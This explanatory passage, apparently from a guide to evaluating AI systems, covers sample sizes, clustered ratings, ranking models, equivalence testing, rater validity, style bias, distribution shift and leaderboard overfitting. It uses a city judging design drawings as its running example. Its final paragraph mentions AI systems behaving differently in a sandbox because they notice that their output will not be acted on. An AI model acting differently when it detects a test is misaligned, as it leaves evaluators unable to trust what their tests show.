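The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a coin toss to measure the evidence in each judgement, which is about 2d² for a small margin d. If B is slightly and equally better at squares, parks, playgrounds and bus shelters, a judgement provides the same evidence whichever kind of design it covers. If the margins differ but the city doesn't know how, any kind of design it neglects might be the one where B is better. So in the worst case, no plan can do much better than dividing the judgements in proportion to how often each kind of design comes up.

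The exception is a difference concentrated in a few kinds of design. Suppose the city commissions 20 kinds equally often, and B wins 80% of comparisons on four of them and 50% on the rest. B's overall win rate is 56%, but about 30 judgements on those four kinds would reveal a difference. The city could test all 20 briefly, then spend the rest of its budget where the gap looked largest. That would show that B is better at at least one kind of design, but not that residents prefer it overall.

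Lee tried this two-stage plan on existing votes. It gave no benefit on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models, which is still far too low to be useful.

### Many ratings of the same few outputs

All of these numbers are valid only if the judgements are independent. Suppose the city gets its 730 judgements by having each system draw ten sites and asking 73 residents about each pair of drawings. If system B happens to draw the market square better than it usually would, all 73 residents who judge that site will see the same unusually good drawing, so their judgements will not be independent.

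The standard correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

Design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of judgements per site, and ρ is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between sites. Dividing the number of judgements by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgements. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 72 × 0.1 = 8.2, so 730 judgements are equivalent to 89 independent ones. The city planned to detect a 56% win rate, but it can now reliably detect only win rates of about 67% or higher.

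Recruiting more residents would barely help. The judgements of one site are never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones, however many people judge it. Here that limit is ten, so ten sites can't provide more than 100. Spreading the same 730 judgements over 365 sites, two per site, would make them equivalent to 664 independent ones.

Repeated answers or ratings can provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 AI answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt (ρ) was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and those ten ratings provided as much information as between one and two independent ones.

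The same arithmetic applies when a few people do all the judging. The 25 Montréal residents gave 1,000 decisive answers, or 40 each on average. If ρ between residents were 0.1, those answers would be equivalent to about 204 independent ones. That is well above the 66 needed to detect the reported 70% win rate, so this kind of clustering doesn't threaten the result.

Evaluators can estimate ρ from the data by using clustered standard errors, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. Lee tried this on Chatbot Arena and found that clustering had almost no effect, because nearly every vote on a given pair of models concerned a different prompt. But Lee clustered the votes by prompt, so this check would miss the effect of one person voting hundreds of times.

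Repeated ratings of a drawing count in full when the city is choosing between two finished drawings for one site. It has no wider set of drawings to generalise to, so 730 residents who answer independently provide 730 judgements. If the city is choosing a system to design future squares, it needs to compare drawings for many sites.

### From comparisons to rankings

With more than two systems, evaluators usually combine the votes using the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system i a score θᵢ and assumes that

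P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A computer then finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one system's score and measures the others against it. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side and converts the scores to the Elo scale.

The model can rank systems that nobody has compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C about 69% of the time. This assumes that one number captures each system's strength. If residents prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their votes.

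Evaluators can use few judgements per pair because each judgement helps to place every system. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) ranked 24 systems with 3,180 judgements from 106 people, about 12 for each possible pair. The researchers chose the panel size by simulating judgements and counting how often these recovered the ranking. The smallest panel they tried that reached their 90% target had 80 people.

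Close contests at the top still need a very large number of votes. In November 2026 the two leading models on Arena, as the site is now called, scored 1527 and 1520, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese press report. A seven-point gap means the leader should win 51% of direct comparisons, which would take about 26,000 votes to establish. IT之家 reported that in September the top two were only two points apart, less than their margins of error of five and four points, even though they had 27,189 and 72,099 votes.

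One remedy is to publish a range of ranks for each model. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) does this for 45 models, using about 140,000 public Arena votes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first. The model listed second could have been anywhere from second to seventh, and the one listed seventh anywhere from second to eighth.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough for one version of GPT-4 to overtake another. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have an outsized influence because a vote pulls on the scores in proportion to how unlikely its result was. If a system has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls 19 times as hard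 as a win.

| Votes from | Removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench (human judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, which confidence intervals can also reveal. But they also found that on some leaderboards, a model that was the sole leader even after allowing for sampling error lost that position when a small fraction of votes was removed. Confidence intervals can miss this.

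Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench rankings are more robust because the benchmark uses expert judges and carefully written questions. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since rankings from AI judges on MT-Bench were also fairly robust. MT-Bench also compares only six models, so a near-tie at the top is less likely.

### No difference found, or no difference?

Suppose the city compares its current system with a cheaper one, and the cheaper one wins 48 of 100 comparisons. The difference is not statistically significant, but 100 judgements are too few to show that the two are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the cheaper system's win rate runs from about 38% to 58%, so residents might still clearly prefer the current system.

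To show that the systems are equivalent, the city starts by assuming that they differ by at least a margin m, the largest difference it is willing to ignore. It then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out that the cheaper system is worse by m or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by m or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the city can call the systems equivalent within ±m. In practice, it checks that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m.

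If the systems are exactly equal, 90% power requires

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² / 4m² ≈ 2.71 / m²

With a margin of 0.05, which treats any win rate from 45% to 55% as equivalent, a comparison needs about 1,080 judgements. If the cheaper system's true win rate is 48%, the number rises to about 2,400, because the interval must be narrower to stay within the margin.

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated. Annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers with and without the watermark, in five languages, and showed no significant preference in any of them. Sander and colleagues then tested whether the two versions' shares of wins differed by less than five percentage points. The watermark passed this test in four languages. Of the 1,000 Arabic pairs, the watermarked answer won 201 and the ordinary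 one 181, a gap of two points. The 90% interval for that gap reached 5.2 points, so the Arabic results showed neither a difference nor equivalence.

These tests counted ties as evidence that people couldn't tell the answers apart. That is reasonable when annotators call both answers equally good. But the ties also included 706 pairs on which three annotators gave three different verdicts, and such disagreement doesn't show that they saw no difference between the answers.

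A difference can also be detectable but too small to matter. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated two systems on a five-point scale, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The interval barely excluded zero and lay within the chosen margin of 0.25.

With a margin of 0.2, the same ratings would have failed. *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021) found equivalence in 56% of its tests with a fixed margin, but in only 17% with a margin based on the standard deviation. Anyone who picks the margin after seeing the results can therefore often get the answer they want.

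Researchers often justify a margin by the spread of the ratings. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, used a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that three points is too small for readers to care about. The city can do better by working back from its decision. If the cheaper system would save enough to justify a win rate as low as 45%, the margin is 0.05, and the city should record it before anyone votes. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed AI model performed as well as the original on automated benchmarks, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance.

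## If raters agree, are they measuring the right thing?

Validity is how far ratings track the quality they are supposed to measure. A panel can be reliable without being valid, and reliability coefficients can't show when this has happened. To see why, split each rating into three parts:

rating = Q + b + e

Here b is a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for drawings with a flattering sunset, and e is one rater's own error. Averaging across raters reduces e but not b. The ICC counts any difference that raters agree on as a difference between the designs, so a shared preference for sunsets even makes a panel look more reliable.

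*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI judges, demonstrates this with simulated data. The simulated judges were built to favor long answers, and the first five steps of the reliability analysis did not detect this bias. The variation that the analysis counted as real was larger for the judges (1.09) than for the simulated human raters (0.87), partly because it included the effect of answer length.

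### Two panels and 1,600 summaries

The clearest case with human raters comes from news summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected 16 AI systems' summaries of 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts had all written research on summarisation. The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had good records there. Both groups received the same instructions.

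Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the panels' average scores. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, went back to the data to find out what each panel had measured. For coherence, the reliability of the experts' average was 0.79 and that of the crowd's was 0.83. If both panels had measured the same thing, only random error would have kept their averages apart, and the correlation between them should have been about

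√(0.79 × 0.83) = 0.81

It was 0.04. On the other three criteria it ranged from 0.006 to 0.072.

One of the articles was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. The experts gave a good summary of it 5.0 on every criterion, while the crowd gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. Another summary had a misplaced "he" that made it sound as if the tourist filming the scene had fallen over. The experts gave that one 2.0 for consistency, and the crowd gave it 3.4.

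Narayanan then checked where each panel's scores varied, using η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation in scores that lies between groups. Grouping the summaries by system shows whether a panel thought some systems were better than others, and grouping them by article shows whether it scored some articles' summaries higher regardless of which system wrote them.

| | Share explained by system | Share explained by article |
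|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | about 0.01 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Expected by chance | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The experts' scores depended on the system and, for most criteria, on the article too, whereas the crowd's scores depended on the article but not at all on the system. Scores like the crowd's might reflect something true about the articles, but they can't help anyone choose between two systems, even with a reliability of 0.83.

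Nobody knows what the crowdworkers were responding to. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that an overall impression had coloured all four of the crowd's scores, but this can't explain much of the gap, because the crowd's overall scores barely correlate with the experts' overall scores either (0.068). Summary length doesn't explain the gap either. Articles account for at most 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, yet most of the variation in those scores repeats from one crowdworker to the next. The crowdworkers must therefore also have agreed about which summaries of the same article were better, without favouring any system. A clerical error could produce this pattern. If somebody had attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other, but the differences between systems would vanish. Narayanan confirmed that the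 data reproduce the published agreement figures, but such a mix-up wouldn't change those figures.

The check also doesn't show which panel was right. The example of the guard favours the experts, because who fell over is a matter of fact, but Fabbri and colleagues chose it to illustrate a problem. Unlike the crowd, the experts had a second round in which they saw one another's scores and reconsidered the ones that stood out, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd's alpha was 0.49, so anyone choosing a panel by first-round reliability would have chosen the crowd.

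A lack of correlation between two panels of raters would not be visible in most benchmarks. Averaging two uncorrelated panels with equal weight and equal spread gives a score that correlates 0.71 with each, which looks like a respectable measure of both. Narayanan examined 13 datasets used to validate AI judges and found that only SummEval allowed panels to be compared on individual items. Many of the others don't identify separate panels.

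### An earlier case in translation

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found a similar split in machine translation. Professional translators marked every error in entries from a 2020 translation competition. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation last of nine entries. The professionals ranked both human translations they saw above every machine entry.

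Part of that difference came from the method, since the competition's raters compared each entry with a reference translation and never saw the Chinese original. But Freitag and colleagues also had professionals and crowdworkers use the same seven-point scale. The professionals again ranked the two human translations first and second. The crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh, and gave first place to a machine translation that the professionals had ranked seventh. The crowdworkers' average scores all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so some of these rankings may be due to chance.

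Linguists deliberately paraphrased a German translation to stray from the wording of the original. On the seven-point scale, professionals ranked it third of ten, ahead of every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

### Length, formatting and tone

Of the biases raters share, a preference for longer answers has the most evidence. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a leaderboard where users compare chatbot answers. On it, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other and 20% when it was that much shorter. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that annotators in one collection chose the longer answer in about 70% of usable comparisons.

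These figures alone don't show a bias, because longer answers may be better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tried to separate length from quality. They had an AI model write legal documents at three set levels of quality and asked lawyers to compare them. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. So they had the model rewrite the worse document to be longer than the better one by about the same margin, and brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

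Suppose being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. Write L for the effect of length and S for everything else:

50 + S + L = 70.3

50 + S − L = 43.7

Then L is 13.3 points and S is 7.0, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the better document's original lead, with an uncertainty range of roughly 44% to 94%. Rewriting may also have added useful analysis to the worse documents, in which case some of L reflects quality rather than length.

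Formatting has a smaller effect. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. After allowing for length, vocabulary and other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other had 11% higher odds of winning, which raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary had a slightly larger effect. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

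Using expert raters only partly protects against measuring the wrong thing. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied 26,804 comparisons by clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. For the model the clinicians preferred most, 18% of harmlessness scores were below zero, meaning that a clinician saw a real safety problem. The figure was 6.8% for a model near the bottom of the preference ranking. The models didn't all face the same cases, so the comparison between them isn't fair, but the results do show that clinicians can prefer a model that often fails on safety.

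Elhassan and colleagues also report that "surface" features predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. This finding is weaker than it sounds because they counted clarity and completeness as surface features, and an incomplete answer about drug interactions is flawed in content as well as presentation.

There is much less evidence about confident tone and flattery. A program can count words and asterisks, but to detect flattery it has to interpret the sentence. Elhassan and colleagues warn that confident answers may win comparisons for the wrong reasons, but they did not measure how often that happens. They did look for signs of caution, such as refusing to answer or referring the patient elsewhere, and found that these had a negligible influence on clinicians' choices. Chatbot Arena's organisers have developed an adjustment for emotional tone. In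 *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduce it by observing that recent models seem more expressive than their predecessors.

### Adjusting for style

Leaderboards usually handle length and formatting by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, did this in August 2024:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ + γz))

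Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length, so 20 extra words count for more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. A computer estimates γ along with the scores, in effect by checking how much better a model does when its answer is the longer one. When Li and colleagues adjusted for length, headers, bold text and lists, length mattered most. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

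Suppose system B wins 56% of comparisons of squares, a lead of 0.24 on the model's scale, but its drawings are more lavish, and γz averages 0.30. The adjusted lead is −0.06, so B would win only 48.5% of comparisons between equally lavish drawings, and the city would now choose system A.

Whether it should depends on what makes B's drawings lavish. The adjustment removes a bias if they have better sunsets, but it removes credit for shade if they have more trees. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of control changes what the ratings measure and removes any quality that goes along with style. *MedArena* (2026), a site where clinicians compare AI answers, adjusts for whether an answer has citations, which many doctors would consider part of a good answer.

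People's preference for longer answers also seems to be partly genuine. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. A leaderboard that removes the effect of length therefore discards some of what its users want.

Adjusting Compar:IA's ranking for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. To test whether adjustment helps, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with benchmarks that don't rely on votes, such as tests of science, mathematics and coding. If style had been hiding the models' real abilities, adjustment should have brought the rankings closer to the benchmarks. The correlation with a broad index of capability was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the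 full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, though each difference could be due to chance. The benchmarks cover only part of what voters care about, so these results don't prove that the raw ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

Statistical adjustment also fails when style and substance almost always vary together. If the better document is longer 99.3% of the time, as in the lawyers' original comparisons, the votes provide almost no information for estimating γ separately. The alternative is to vary the style on purpose, which is difficult with text, because a longer memo usually has more content, but easy with drawings. The city can render one design twice, at noon and at sunset, and show each version to half the residents. Any difference in average scores beyond sampling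 error is due to the lighting.

The city can also use a simple rule to decide what to adjust for in drawings. It should remove the effect of anything that is in the picture but won't be in the square, such as the sunset, and keep the effect of the trees. This rule doesn't work for a chatbot's answer, because the user receives the bold text along with everything else.

### Which kinds of validity can the city test?

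Researchers divide validity into several kinds, and most of them can be tested before anything is built.

| Kind | Question | A test for the square | Needs an independent metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the criteria cover what matters? | Ask stallholders, parents and people who cross it at night what is missing | No |
| Convergent | Do different measures of one thing agree? | Compare accessibility scores from drawings with scores from a full-size mock-up | No |
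| Discriminant | Do measures of different things come apart? | Check whether safety scores merely repeat beauty scores | No |
| Predictive | Do ratings forecast results? | Count visitors after it opens | Yes |

The SummEval panels failed the test of convergent validity, which is whether two measures of the same quality agree. Passing this test is less informative than failing it, because two panels that look at the same sunset will agree for the wrong reason. The two measures should have as little in common as possible, so the table pairs a drawing with a mock-up.

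The SummEval experts' scores had problems with discriminant validity. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), the correlation between coherence and relevance scores sometimes reached 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the correlation between different experts' scores on the same criterion (0.69 to 0.81). The experts may have scored one general impression twice, or coherent summaries may really have been more relevant, just as safe squares may be more attractive. The city could test this by including an attractive square full of blind corners. If residents still give it a high score for safety, they are scoring its looks.

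That is a small case of a more general test, in which evaluators build a difference into the outputs and see whether raters notice it. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers favoured the document designed to be better 66.9% of the time when they compared documents directly, but only 54.2% of the time when they scored them with a rubric. The test measures validity only if nothing else changes with the built-in difference. In this case the better documents were also longer, so the later experiment on length makes the result harder to interpret.

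Testing predictive validity requires a later result that reflects quality. Yang and colleagues rejected court outcomes as a test of legal briefs, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Visitor counts have the same weakness, because a square beside a railway station will be busy whatever it looks like. The city would need to compare squares on similar sites.

### Who belongs on the panel?

Experts belong on a panel when quality depends on something that others can't see, such as a mistranslation or an undersized beam, but they aren't automatically the right judges of everything else. The SummEval experts studied summarisation, and their scores are good evidence of whether a summary misreports an article. Newspaper readers are the right judges of whether it tells them what they wanted to know, and neither SummEval's experts nor its crowd workers were a sample of those readers.

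Users know things that experts may not, such as which benches are too low to get up from. But a square also affects people who will never use it. A woman whose bedroom overlooks the market stalls has a stake in when they open, even if she shops elsewhere. A panel recruited from visitors to the old square would leave her out, as would one recruited from people who enjoy rating drawings online. Scale AI's users had a median age of 31, and 89% had a college degree. Adding more users from the same source would make their average rating more precise but no more representative of the public.

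Even a representative panel can give the wrong answer to a particular question. Suppose two of the 25 residents use wheelchairs and give the square a 2 for accessibility, because the only ramp is behind the bins. The other 23 give it 4.5. The average is 4.3, and a representative panel of 2,500 would average about the same. The city should recruit more wheelchair users and report their accessibility scores separately.

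## Do ratings on test inputs hold for other inputs?

Even a good panel judges only the designs it sees. Suppose a city tries out an AI system on 100 commissions. Ninety are small projects, such as benches and bus shelters, and residents approve of 90% of those designs. Ten are large projects, such as squares and parks, and residents approve of 40%. The overall approval rate is 85%. Next year the city plans to use the system for equal numbers of small and large projects. If the approval rate for each kind stays the same, overall approval will fall to 65% because a larger share of the projects will be large.

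This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in a test and those met in use. Write t(k) for the share of test inputs that are of type k, u(k) for that type's share in use, and a(k) for its approval rate:

Approval in the test = Σ t(k) × a(k) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

Approval in use = Σ u(k) × a(k) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

### Reweighting, and where it fails

The city can calculate the 65% from its old ratings by weighting each one by u(k)/t(k). A small project's rating gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a large project's rating gets a weight of 5. This makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on ten designs. With one rating per design, the 95% confidence interval is about 15 points either way. A test with 50 projects of each size would have narrowed that to about 8 points, and reaching the same precision with the original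 mix would take roughly 380 commissions.

Reweighting assumes that a(k) is the same in use as in the test. If the ten large projects were all parks and next year's are all bus stations, the 40% may not apply to them. The city could define narrower types, but then it would have fewer ratings of each.

For a type that the city never tested, t(k) is zero and there are no ratings to reweight. Suppose 20% of next year's commissions are footbridges, an untested type, and residents approve of 85% of everything else. Overall approval is 0.8 × 0.85 plus 0.2 times the unknown rate for footbridges, so it can lie anywhere from 68% to 88%. Another thousand ratings of benches and parks would not narrow that range, but an assumption about footbridges would. If the city is confident that approval of footbridges will be between 40% and 85%, the range shrinks to between 76% and 85%, though this holds only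 if the assumption is correct.

Untested types can also reverse a comparison. If system B's approval rate is 10 points higher than system A's on the tested 80%, its overall lead could be anywhere from −12 to +28 points. B would need a lead of more than 25 points on the tested types to be sure of leading overall, whatever the ratings on footbridges.

### Changing inputs and changing raters

Inputs of the same type also change over time. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, scored 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents. The tasks had known answers, so changes in raters couldn't affect the results. A model's score on the latest year's tasks predicted its score on the next year's with about a third less error than its average over all previous years did. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on questions about newer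 news articles but worse at predicting what newer scientific papers would cite, so a city can't correct an old test result just by subtracting a few points for its age.

Different users also send different inputs. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) sorted real chatbot prompts by date, place and type of user. It trained small models on one group's prompts and tested them on another group's, against models trained on that second group's prompts. The mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons on average, as decided by an AI judge. Some of the gap may come from heavy users who repeatedly send nearly the same prompt. The result suggests that groups of users differ enough to matter, though it measures the harm from training on the wrong prompts rather than the error in a test score.

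Raters can change while the outputs stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie, or say that both answers were bad. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1%. Long-term voters became harsher, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

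The voting records don't include the prompt text, so harder prompts could explain part of the rise. But the rise persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, subject and difficulty. If the raters did change, accept-or-reject verdicts go out of date faster than comparisons.

The city can check whether residents' standards have changed by including some old designs in each new test. If approval of those designs has fallen from 80% to 72%, residents have probably become stricter, and a similar fall for the system's new designs doesn't mean that the system has got worse. Chen and colleagues tried a similar correction, estimating how harsh voters were each month from votes on other models and subtracting that from each model's own results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

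### Harder inputs and weaker raters

Harder inputs can make the system worse and, at the same time, make its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the raters have to decide whether designs are structurally sound:

| | Small projects | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that are sound | 90% | 50% |
| Raters approve a sound design | 95% | 95% |
| Raters approve an unsound design | 10% | 80% |
| Overall approval | 86.5% | 87.5% |
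| Approved designs that are unsound | 1% | 46% |

These invented numbers show how approval can rise by one point while the share of sound designs falls by 40. Reweighting would correctly predict the approval rate for large projects, but it doesn't help because approval no longer tracks quality.

AI judges provide some evidence that mistakes can become harder to notice. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to difficult mathematics problems, then tested them on newer models' answers. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%. Each test paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judges' accuracy didn't depend on how often the models made mistakes. All the judges were less accurate on the newer models' answers. One plausible reason is that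 a stronger model's wrong answers look more like right ones. Retraining on newer answers helped. The judges were also less accurate on problems that weren't in their training data.

The judges in that experiment missed a larger share of the newer models' mistakes, but this was partly offset because those models made fewer of them. The city is worse off, because large projects contain more mistakes and the mistakes are harder to spot. People may cope with unfamiliar work better than these judges did, since an engineer who has never checked a footbridge can look up how to do it.

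### Approval models on unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift affects approval models too. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that they were less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, and even less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

In RewardBench, the most widely used test of approval models, the model picks the better of two answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, mostly with prompts that had never appeared in a public test. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it. Part of that drop comes from the change in format. In most of the new test, the model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. If its mistakes were independent, a model that prefers the correct answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time would prefer it to all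 three 73% of the time, so the format alone would lower its score by 17 points.

Real mistakes tend to overlap, so adding more answers to choose from lowers scores less than it would if mistakes were independent. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the best of 24 approval models scored 70% when choosing between two answers. With independent mistakes, it would have scored 34% when choosing among four, but the best score was 49%. So the new prompts probably explain part of the 20-point fall on RewardBench 2, though nobody can tell how much from the two scores.

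RMGAP's own 49% is low for a different reason. Its four answers differ in style, and each prompt calls for one of them. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to teenagers. An approval model that has learned one general idea of a good answer will often choose the same answer for both. AI models wrote the prompts and answers, and Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the results by hand. The score therefore measures how well approval models match the intended style, not how well they predict real users' choices.

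Approval models can do much worse when the task is new. ByteDance's *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and kept only pairs where at least two of three trained annotators favoured the same text. Four standard approval models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers cite 95% accuracy for such models on RewardBench. Two of the four models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error, but leaving out both sets raises the average only to about 55%. Three models that write out their reasoning before choosing scored between 50% and 82%, depending on the model and the language.

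Training an approval model on ratings from a new domain helps it predict ratings there. *LitBench* (2025) found that approval models trained on preferences about creative writing predicted those preferences better than general-purpose chatbots did. It would therefore help a city whose approval model has learned only from ratings of benches to collect some ratings of footbridges before using the model to judge footbridges.

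A model that copes with one kind of shift in inputs may not cope with another. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared ordinary approval models with language models that score answers using their own output probabilities. The language models were weaker when the wording changed but did as well or better when the subject changed. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF produced a significantly worse system when the system's training prompts differed from the reward model's, even if the reward model had a good benchmark score.

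### What leaderboard prompts leave out

Chatbot Arena's test inputs are the prompts its visitors choose to type. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these prompts differ from those in commercial use. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents, and its visitors are disproportionately software developers. A released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A planning office that wants to summarise 300-page environmental reports can't learn much from votes on these prompts. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, but anyone can check the character limit and the released conversations.

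The mix of prompts also changes. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Meanwhile, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, so their scores largely reflect earlier prompts. The researchers simulated this with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second, so it would win less than half of their contests if the second kind made up more than 57% of the tasks. When the researchers shifted the mix towards the second kind and retired one model halfway through, the final ranking was completely different from the ranking when they kept all four.

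Although the mix of prompts changes, about 7% of those Cohere received through the site in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. A developer with one month's prompts therefore has some of the next month's test prompts in advance.

To test how much training on Chatbot Arena data might help a model, *The Leaderboard Illusion* trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data coming from the site. An AI judge compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The paper treats this contrast as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the quirks of the test instead of getting better in general. That is only partly convincing, because practice at answering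 chat prompts may well improve a model's answers to other chat prompts, and a multiple-choice test would not measure that improvement.

Developers can also exploit a leaderboard by testing many versions and publishing the best. Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the luckiest would score about two standard errors too high on average, and new votes would tend to lower its score.

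### A sandbox is a shift too

Even with the right inputs and raters, a sandbox test can differ from real use because an AI system responds to everything it is shown, including clues that nobody will act on its output. The city wants to know how the system behaves without those clues, which the test doesn't measure.

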